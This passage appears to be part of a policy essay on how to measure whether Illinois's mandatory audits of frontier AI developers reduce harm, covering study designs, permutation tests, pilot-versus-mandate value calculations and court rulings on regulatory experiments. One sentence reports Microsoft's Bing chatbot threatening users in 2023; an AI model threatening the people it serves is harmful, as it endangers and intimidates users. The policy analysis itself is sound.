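A regression discontinuity study needs many companies close to the threshold, but few AI developers are likely to have revenue near $500 million and also train models above the Act's computing threshold. Google, Meta and Nvidia have revenues hundreds of times larger. Comparing them with a company that earns $400 million would reflect the differences between giants and start-ups more than the effect of audits.

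The number of candidates may grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But one company can own several of these models, and most of their developers may still be far from $500 million.

Companies may also try to stay below the threshold. *Regulatory Thresholds and Compliance with Audit Requirements* describes how American nonprofits bunch around the revenue levels that trigger a compulsory audit. Breuer, in *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?*, found that compulsory audits of company accounts impose a fixed cost that deters smaller firms from entering a market. A threshold can therefore change which companies exist, as well as which side of it they are on.

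Even a little bunching can make useless audits look effective. Suppose ten developers are just above the threshold and ten are just below it. In each group, seven careful developers have four incidents a year each and three careless ones have nine each, so both groups average 5.5. If the three careless developers above the threshold delay enough sales to fall below it, the average becomes 4 above the threshold and 6.3 below. The audits then appear to prevent 2.3 incidents per developer a year, even though they prevent none.

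Illinois counts affiliates' revenue towards the threshold, so a developer cannot avoid it just by splitting itself up. A fast-growing company is also unlikely to give up much revenue for long to avoid the cost of an audit. It might still delay a contract from December to January, which would put off the audit duty for a year.

It would help if states set different thresholds for mandatory audits. Duguay (2018), in *The Economic Consequences of Financial Audit Regulation in the Charitable Sector*, could study American charities because states exempt charities of different sizes from audits. The results suggest that donors rely less on a charity's reputation where audits are compulsory. But no other state yet requires audits of frontier AI developers, so there is no second threshold to compare.

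### Why other states are a poor comparison

A difference-in-differences study could compare the change in incidents in Illinois with the change in, say, Texas. But a developer that improves its safeguards because of an Illinois audit will probably improve them for everyone. If incidents fall from ten to seven in both states as a result, the estimated effect is −3 − (−3) = 0, although the audits prevented three incidents in each state.

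Companies are already moving towards a single set of practices. Crowell & Moring report that OpenAI has published one governance framework designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and they advise developers to run one compliance programme for all three. The Illinois law also applies to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models.

When no single state is a good match, some researchers use synthetic control. They weight other states so that their average closely tracks the past figures of the state with the new law. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) mentions this method as an option when difference-in-differences is unsuitable. Synthetic control would not help in Illinois, because every state in the average would receive the same improved models.

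Comparisons between places work better when the organisation that uses the AI makes the important decisions locally, as employers do with hiring tools in New York City.

For frontier developers, a comparison within each company may be more useful. The Illinois audit covers promises about catastrophic risk, but a developer also makes promises about privacy and other subjects. An evaluator could check how many of each kind the company kept before and after 2028. If it kept 70 per cent of each kind in 2027, then 85 per cent of the audited promises and 75 per cent of the others in 2029, the estimated effect on compliance would be 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. This estimate would be too high if staff had neglected privacy to prepare for the audit, and too low if the audit had made the company more careful about everything.

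### Judging chance with only a few companies

Ordinary standard errors can be far too small when a rule covers only a few companies. Gipper and colleagues faced this problem when they studied inspections of audit firms. They had data on 4,289 American client companies, but the same chance events may affect clients of the same audit firm. There were too few large audit firms to calculate reliable standard errors by firm, so they calculated them by client company. The result may therefore be less precise than a sample of that size would normally give.

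A permutation test doesn't rely on those standard errors. The analyst calculates the estimate for the companies that had audits, then recalculates it for every other group of the same size, as if that group had been audited. The p-value is the share of all these estimates that are at least as far from zero as the estimate for the audited companies.

Suppose that two developers have audits and six do not. Yearly incidents change by −6 and −4 at the audited developers, and by −5, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the others. The averages are −5 and 0, so the estimated effect is −5. The variance of the changes is 2 in the first group and 8 in the second, which gives a standard error of

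√(2/2 + 8/6) ≈ 1.5.

The estimate is 3.3 standard errors from zero. By the usual large-sample calculation, chance alone would produce a result like this only about once in 1,000 times. But that calculation assumes that the small gap between −6 and −4 reliably shows how much incidents vary at audited companies, and the gap comes from only two companies.

There are 28 ways to choose two developers from eight. Three of those pairs, including the real one, give an estimate of at least 5 in either direction. The permutation test's p-value is therefore 3 ÷ 28, or about 11 per cent, so the evidence is much weaker than it seemed.

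With one audited company, the test needs at least 19 others for the p-value to be as low as 5 per cent. It can't be used if every developer in the study has an audit, because there are no unaudited developers to swap in. The test also treats each pair as equally likely to have been audited, which is true in a lottery but not in Illinois, where size determines who is audited. Large developers probably have larger swings in their incident counts, so the analyst should at least compare incidents per user.

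### What to collect before 2028

Illinois will collect incident reports for a year before its audits begin. The Act, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, starts the framework and audit duties in 2028 but gives no separate date for the section on incident reports. Two law firms, Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Latham & Watkins (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), say the Act's other main duties start on 1 January 2027. Developers will therefore have to report critical safety incidents from that date, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

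This duty also covers frontier developers with revenues below $500 million, which need no audit and so could form a comparison group. However, the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers, so the smaller ones may report less fully. The larger problem is that the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that both groups may have none to report.

The public may not see a separate figure for 2027. Individual reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the state's first summary is not due until 1 January 2029. Under the Act, each summary covers incidents reviewed since the previous one, so the first could combine the year before audits began with the first year of audits. The state agency could avoid this by publishing a total for each year, or by giving researchers confidential access to the dated reports.

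Leuz (2018), in *Evidence-Based Policymaking*, argues that the biggest obstacle to measuring the effects of financial regulation is a lack of detailed data, which researchers can hardly get without regulators' help. For AI audits, evaluators should start collecting records of near misses, the results of identical secret tests on each developer's products, and data on how much each product is used. Monthly figures would show whether companies were already improving. Evaluators also need to know when each company first hires an outside auditor, which some may do under the White House accord.

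Developers should also keep their 2027 models available for independent testing. If researchers invent a better safety test in 2029, they could run it on models from before and after the audits began. Otherwise, they would have to compare results from an old test and a new one.

Figures from 2027 will not be a clean baseline, because companies may already be preparing for their first audit. Evaluators should therefore also gather records from before July 2026, when the governor signed the law. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) examines how to allow for early reactions and differing trends together. For example, suppose a study estimates an effect of −3 incidents per company. If preparation prevented up to two incidents per company in 2027, and the companies' trends could have differed by one in either direction, the true effect lies between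 −6 and −2.

### Tracing what happened after a finding

Researchers can also follow individual audit findings to see whether they led to repairs, a method called process tracing. They would look for dated records of the finding, the decision to act on it, the repair and a new test. They would also check whether engineers had planned to fix the fault before the audit.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks it equally likely that the audit caused a repair and that the company would have made it regardless. The researcher then finds an email in which a manager orders the repair because of the auditor's report. If such an email would exist in 60 per cent of cases where the audit was the cause and in 10 per cent of the others, the probability that the audit caused the repair rises to

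0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%.

PCAOB inspections produce some of the records this method needs. If inspectors criticise an audit firm's quality controls, the regulator publishes the criticism unless the firm satisfies the regulator within 12 months. Illinois sets no such deadline for AI developers, but the next year's auditor could still follow up on each recommendation in the previous report, including any the developer redacted from the public version.

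Researchers should trace every finding or a random sample of them, since a company will prefer to discuss its successes. Even tracing every finding would miss repairs made before the auditor arrived, and would not show that later repairs prevented any harm. Still, if companies ignored nearly all the findings, it would be hard to argue that the findings themselves had reduced harm.

### Forecasts and simulations

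Before audits begin, a government can ask experts to record what they expect to happen with audits and without them. This stops people from claiming later that they had always expected the result, and shows which experts are worth listening to next time. In the study of nudge units, for example, people who worked professionally with nudges made the better forecasts.

Forecasts cannot replace the missing comparison group. Suppose experts put the chance of a serious incident in 2028 at 10 per cent if the Illinois audits go ahead and 14 per cent if Congress blocks them. Only one of those forecasts can ever be checked. The four-point difference may not be the experts' estimate of the audits' effect, because Congress might introduce federal rules at the same time as blocking the state audits.

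Simulations can explore both situations, but only under the assumptions researchers build into them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) modelled six AI developers, an organisation that tests their models, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The developers', funders' and regulator's decisions were made by language models in one version and by fixed rules in another.

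The researchers used the simulation to study secret tests, which should make it harder for developers to tune their models to the questions. In the version with language models, making all 13 tests secret narrowed the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction for ten tests but widened it for three. In those three, the secret questions gave more credit for abilities that developers had already built up, so scores rose but customers were no better served.

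Dave and colleagues call their simulation "a laboratory, not a crystal ball", and they only sketched how it could be used to study audits. In the sketch, a developer promises to spend a certain amount on safety, and the regulator later checks and penalises any shortfall. Running this could reveal side effects to look for in a real evaluation, such as developers promising less so that their promises are easier to keep. An evaluator could then check whether real developers weaken their safety frameworks before the first audits in 2028.

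## When should a government wait for the evidence, and when act first?

A government should wait for a pilot if the pilot can give an answer soon, the answer could change the decision, and audits would prevent little harm in the meantime. It has less reason to wait if no study can answer the question in time, as is probably true for frontier AI developers. For hiring or lending software, a government could take a middle course and apply the mandate to a random half of the companies first. Economists disagree about how often regulators should run pilots, and AI researchers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

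### The dispute over regulatory pilots

Clive Lennox, an accounting professor at the University of Southern California, wants regulators to try new audit rules on a random subset of companies before extending them to everyone. The main reason given in *Rethinking Audit Regulation*, USC Marshall's summary of Lennox's white paper, is that once a rule covers every company and auditor, nobody can separate its effect from those of other changes in the economy. Congress reformed the whole American audit market at once after the Enron scandal, and people still argue about which of the reforms worked. Lennox would use random trials to test new ideas, such as letting auditors bet against the shares of former clients so that they would profit if a client's accounts turned out to be misleading. Lennox does not claim that this is good policy, only that a trial could show whether it is.

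Larry Harris, an economist at the same university, is more doubtful about pilots. He and about 40 other economists signed the Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on Evidence-Based Regulation and the Limits of Pilot Studies* (2019). They support evidence-based regulation, but argue that a pilot is often an expensive way to get the evidence. It may cost companies much more than it costs the regulator, and companies that dislike their assigned group may sue. Spillovers can also distort the results, and companies may not bother to adapt to a temporary rule.

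Their main example is a two-year SEC pilot that raised the step between quoted share prices from one cent to five for some companies. Supporters hoped more analysts would cover those companies, but coverage did not increase and investors' trading costs rose substantially. The Roundtable thinks researchers could have predicted the higher costs from existing data. Five cents on a $50 share is the same proportion as one cent on a $10 share, so they could have compared trading in the two.

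The signatories are also suspicious of why some people propose pilots. A regulator that already knows the answer may want to win over sceptics, opponents of a rule may want to delay it, and researchers may want the work. Harris and colleagues returned to this point in 2026, writing that regulators and industry sometimes favour pilots with little scientific value.

Both sides cite Regulation SHO, the pilot that lifted a restriction on short selling. Lennox treats it as a model. The Roundtable calls its results unsurprising, but accepts that they eased public worries about short selling and helped the SEC repeal the restriction. So part of the dispute is whether persuading people is a good enough reason to run a trial.

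The Roundtable would run a pilot if four conditions hold: there is real uncertainty about a rule, the pilot can reduce it without serious spillovers or strategic behaviour, the cost is reasonable compared with other evidence, and the result could persuade a broad enough group of people. AI audits easily meet the first condition, because there are no past data to use and theory does not settle whether audits help. A trial of hiring software could meet the other three. A trial among six frontier developers would probably fail the second, because each developer is large enough to influence the result.

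Regulators can also run some tests without imposing a rule on anyone. *AI and the Pursuit of Audit Quality*, a speech at the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, supports an "Innovation Lab" to test technology-driven audit standards before the regulator adopts them. A similar lab for AI audits could show whether auditors following a draft standard find planted faults, but not whether companies would then fix the faults.

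### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

AI researchers have had a similar argument since 2024, when Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues published an article calling for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. Governor Gavin Newsom argued similarly when he vetoed a California AI safety bill that year, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

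Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. (By the formula for catastrophe-free releases, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent.)

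Casper and colleagues also accuse industries of using calls for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed business ties. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not identify them.

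Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as part of one camp. Industry does not always want more research, either. Stock exchanges, for example, sued to stop the SEC's pilot of limits on their fees. Still, a regulator that asks for more evidence may come to depend on the companies for it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on American AI rules, cites earlier work on "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

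The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can justify delaying a ban on some use of AI, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce information. Their list of 15 process rules includes independent risk assessments. The Illinois audit would count as a process rule, since it checks whether developers follow frameworks they wrote themselves. The federal FRONTIER Act is partly substantive, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model.

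This argument is strong for evidence about the dangers of AI, which auditors may well uncover, but weaker for evidence about whether audits reduce harm. A mandate that starts everywhere on the same day can produce hundreds of pages about each developer and still leave no comparison group. Process rules can also become a burden. The United States requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead with them. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a government estimate that by 2014 the average study took 1,675 days.

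### What an answer is worth

Suppose that audits would cost society 100 a year, in millions of dollars, and would prevent 400 a year of harm if they work and nothing if they don't. The government looks ten years ahead, ignores interest, and believes that the chance that audits work is p. A permanent mandate starting now has an expected value of

10 × (400p − 100).

Alternatively, the government could spend 20 on a one-year pilot that gives a perfect answer, then impose the mandate for the other nine years only if audits work. The expected value is then

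9 × 300p − 20.

At a 40 per cent chance, the permanent mandate is worth 600 and the pilot 1,060. At 90 per cent, the mandate is worth 2,600 and the pilot 2,410. The two are equal at about 75 per cent, so a government that is more confident than that should not wait.

The value of information is how much knowing the answer improves the decision. At 40 per cent, a government that knew the answer immediately and for free could expect 0.4 × 10 × 300 = 1,200, which is 600 more than the permanent mandate. With a pilot, 120 of that is lost to a year's delay and 20 to the pilot's own cost. At 90 per cent, knowing the answer is worth only 100, because the government would very probably have made the right choice anyway, while the delay loses 270.

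All this assumes a perfect pilot. Suppose the study has only 12 per cent statistical power, like the two-year study of six frontier developers described earlier, and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If it finds no significant effect, the chance that audits work falls only from 40 to 38 per cent. Audits are worth their cost whenever that chance is above 25 per cent, so the government should adopt them whatever the study finds. The study's result therefore has no value for the decision, and waiting a year for it reduces the expected total from 600 to 520.

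A government could also impose the mandate at once and repeal it after a year if it fails. With a 40 per cent chance that audits work, this is worth 60 in the first year and 1,080 in the other nine, or 1,140 in total, which is better than the pilot. But this assumes that the mandate produces as much evidence as the pilot would and that repeal is politically possible. If audits don't work and the government never finds out or cannot repeal the law, they waste another 900. For the mandate to beat the pilot, a failure must have at least an 85 per cent chance of being discovered and leading to repeal. That would be hard to achieve, because the law creates an industry of auditors who depend on it.

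A phased mandate, with a lottery to decide which companies start first, makes failure easier to detect. In this example, half of the companies start immediately and the other half start a year later, unless the results show that audits don't work. The table assumes that the first half accounts for half of the costs and benefits, that spillovers are small, and that the study costs 20 and determines without error whether audits work.

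| Policy | Value if the chance of working is 40% | Value if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent mandate now | 600 | 2,600 |
| One-year pilot, then a mandate if audits work | 1,060 | 2,410 |
| Mandate now, with certain repeal after a year if audits fail | 1,140 | 2,690 |
| Half the companies now, the rest after a year if audits work | 1,090 | 2,540 |

The phased mandate does slightly worse than a full mandate that is certain to be repealed if it fails. But if the chance of repeal were only 80 per cent, the full mandate's value at 40 per cent would fall to 1,032, below the phased mandate's 1,090. With a phased mandate, the government also needs a way to end audits for the first half if they fail, though without one it would waste half as much as it would on a full mandate it could not repeal.

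American regulators did something similar with corporate bonds. They published trade prices in stages, covering all eligible bonds by February 2005. According to the Roundtable, three studies of the early stages found that publication reduced customers' trading costs, and the regulators extended it to all the bonds because of those results. However, they had started with large, high-quality bonds, where they expected the least danger. Choosing the first bonds by lottery would have avoided that selection effect.

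Compliance may also become cheaper while the government waits. O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on AI regulation, expect future AI systems to do much of the work, such as running safety tests and writing reports. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once automation has cut compliance costs below a level set in advance. In the example, if the yearly cost fell from 100 to below about 28, a permanent mandate would beat the pilot even with a 40 per cent chance of working. But such a trigger depends only on the cost of a rule, not on its benefit. Audits could become very cheap and still prevent nothing, or dangerous faults could become common while audits were still expensive.

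### When the harm is irreversible

The risk of a catastrophe can reverse the result. Suppose a catastrophe would do 200,000 of harm in the same units, and working audits would reduce its yearly probability by one percentage point. The audits would then prevent an average of 2,000 of harm a year in addition to the original 400. At a 40 per cent chance of working, the permanent mandate is worth 8,600 and the pilot 8,260, so the government should act first. If working audits reduced the probability by only a tenth of a point, the mandate would be worth 1,400 and the pilot 1,780, so the pilot would be the better choice. Nobody can measure which reduction is closer to the truth.

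That comparison still overstates the pilot's value, because it assumes a perfect answer, which no pilot is likely to give about catastrophes. If the government learned nothing and imposed the mandate a year late anyway, the 1,780 would drop to 1,240, less than the value of acting at once. Averages also leave out part of the case for acting, which is that a government can repeal a useless audit requirement and stop paying for it, but can't undo the damage from a catastrophe by adopting audits afterward.

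The same reasoning could justify almost any precaution if its supporters can name a large enough disaster. A government should therefore demand some evidence that audits could help, such as auditors finding planted faults at an acceptable rate. Repealing a mandate also does not undo all its effects. O'Keefe and Frazier note the worry that early rules may entrench existing companies and push technology down a particular path. If only the largest developers can afford a required audit, fewer competitors might remain by the time the government drops the requirement.

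### What courts allow

An American agency may need explicit permission from Congress to run a compulsory pilot. In 2020 the court struck down the fee pilot, in which the SEC planned to cap exchanges' fees at a third of the usual limit for 730 stocks and ban the rebates that exchanges pay to traders for another 730. Judge Edwards (2020), in *New York Stock Exchange LLC, et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, wrote that the SEC had no authority to impose costly and unequal requirements on part of the market "just to gather data". The SEC had not said that the fees were causing a problem, and had no new rule in mind. The court contrasted the fee pilot with the pilot of wider price steps, which Congress had ordered, and with a trial telegram service in a 1970 case, which addressed a known problem.

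Sherry (2020), in *Court vacates SEC's NMS transaction fee pilot*, reports that Judge Pillard agreed with the outcome but called it a close case. In Pillard's view, the SEC may run experiments, but it must first take the position that a problem exists and have grounds to believe that inaction will do more harm than good. The SEC had spent three lines of a 104-page rule identifying the problem.

In 2024 the SEC cut the fee limit for every share priced at $1 or more to the level it had planned to test. The exchanges sued again and lost. Judge Garcia (2025), in *Cboe Global Markets, Inc., et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, wrote for the same court that agencies have no general duty to conduct their own empirical studies and may rely on economic theory if they apply it reasonably. By then the SEC had collected newer research, and it could no longer wait and study because it was also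 reducing the steps between prices, which required lower fees.

Together, the two rulings mean that an agency may find it easier to impose an untested rule on everyone than to test it on a random group. Spitzer and Talley (2014) had already described this tension in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*. Using a model, they found no principled reason to dismiss experiments, but suggested that regulators are probably too eager to run them and judges too reluctant to allow them. They also note that judges have been sceptical of counting the option to abandon a rule as a benefit. In the example above, that option is worth 540, the difference in value between a permanent mandate and one that the government is certain to repeal if it fails.

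A legislature can avoid most of this difficulty by writing the trial into the law. The law should name the harm, describe the audit rule being tested and authorise the agency to apply it to companies chosen by lottery. The 2020 ruling interpreted one statute, and courts in Illinois or in other countries would apply their own law.

### Equal treatment and unequal protection

A lottery burdens some companies and not their competitors. Companies whose shares might be included in the SEC's pilot asked to opt out, and the exchanges complained that it exempted rival trading venues. An AI developer picked for an audit could object that an unaudited competitor can release a model sooner. The government can reduce the unfairness by paying for the audits. A phased mandate also makes the difference temporary, since every company will eventually be audited if audits work.

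The more serious objection concerns people who never agreed to take part. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool is harmed even if the tool was in the comparison group. Medical researchers face the same problem, and generally consider it acceptable to randomise patients when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. A government can make this defence if it thinks audits have a 40 per cent chance of working, but will struggle to if it puts the chance at 90 per cent. In the example, a government that confident would do better to impose the mandate on everyone.

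Delaying a mandate while a pilot runs also leaves people unprotected, though the pilot's critics may overlook these people because nobody assigned them to a group. At 40 per cent, making everyone wait a year allows an expected 160 units of harm that audits would have prevented, while a phased mandate allows 80.

Some protections should also cover the waiting companies. These companies can report serious incidents from the first day, and evaluators should tell the regulator about any dangerous fault they find, as in the illustrative hiring trial.

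### Sunset clauses and decision rules

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This helps when a failed mandate would be hard to repeal, because its supporters would have to win a vote to keep it. The cancelled SEC pilot had a sunset clause.

The danger is that a good law may lapse because the legislature is busy or divided. Suppose that a mandate with a one-year sunset always ends if audits fail, but has only an 80 per cent chance of renewal if they work. At a 40 per cent chance of working, its value is

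60 + 0.8 × 1,080 = 924,

which is less than the pilot's 1,060. Renewal of a working mandate has to be about 93 per cent likely for this policy to match the pilot. A short sunset also gives companies the same reason as a short pilot to hire contractors instead of building a safety team. A government could set the date several years ahead, with a first evaluation well before it.

A sunset clause sets a deadline for the legislature's decision, but a decision rule fixed in advance is needed to establish what evidence should persuade it. The Roundtable recommends that regulators publish a proposed rule and its pilot in the same document, explain how the possible results would affect the decision, and announce how they plan to analyse the data. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a similar blueprint that would match policy responses to different conditions. The decision rule needs to include numbers,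 because Casper and colleagues found the milestones in Bommasani and colleagues' proposal too vague to use.

Suppose the harm without audits is 1,000 a year. Audits costing 100 are then worthwhile only if they reduce it by at least 10 per cent. The law could extend the mandate to every company if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is above 10 per cent, and end the mandate if the whole interval is below 10 per cent. An estimate of 18 per cent with an interval from 4 to 32 meets neither condition, so the law could continue the comparison for one more year.

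The rule must also state what happens if the result is still unclear after that, which is likely wherever incidents are rare. Supporters and opponents of audits will disagree about whether the mandate should continue. In the example, it should continue if the chance that audits work, given the evidence so far, is still above 25 per cent. Agreeing on this before the study would also help to distinguish people who want evidence from people who want delay. Someone who asks for a pilot should be able to name a result that would persuade them to accept a mandate, and a date by which they would decide.

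However, if the government publishes its rule in advance, companies may try to influence the result. If the decision depends on the number of incidents they report, a company that opposes audits might report more incidents from its audited products to make the audits look ineffective. The deciding figure should therefore come from a source that companies don't control, such as test applications sent to employers. An independent team should calculate it, and other researchers should have access to the data to check the result.
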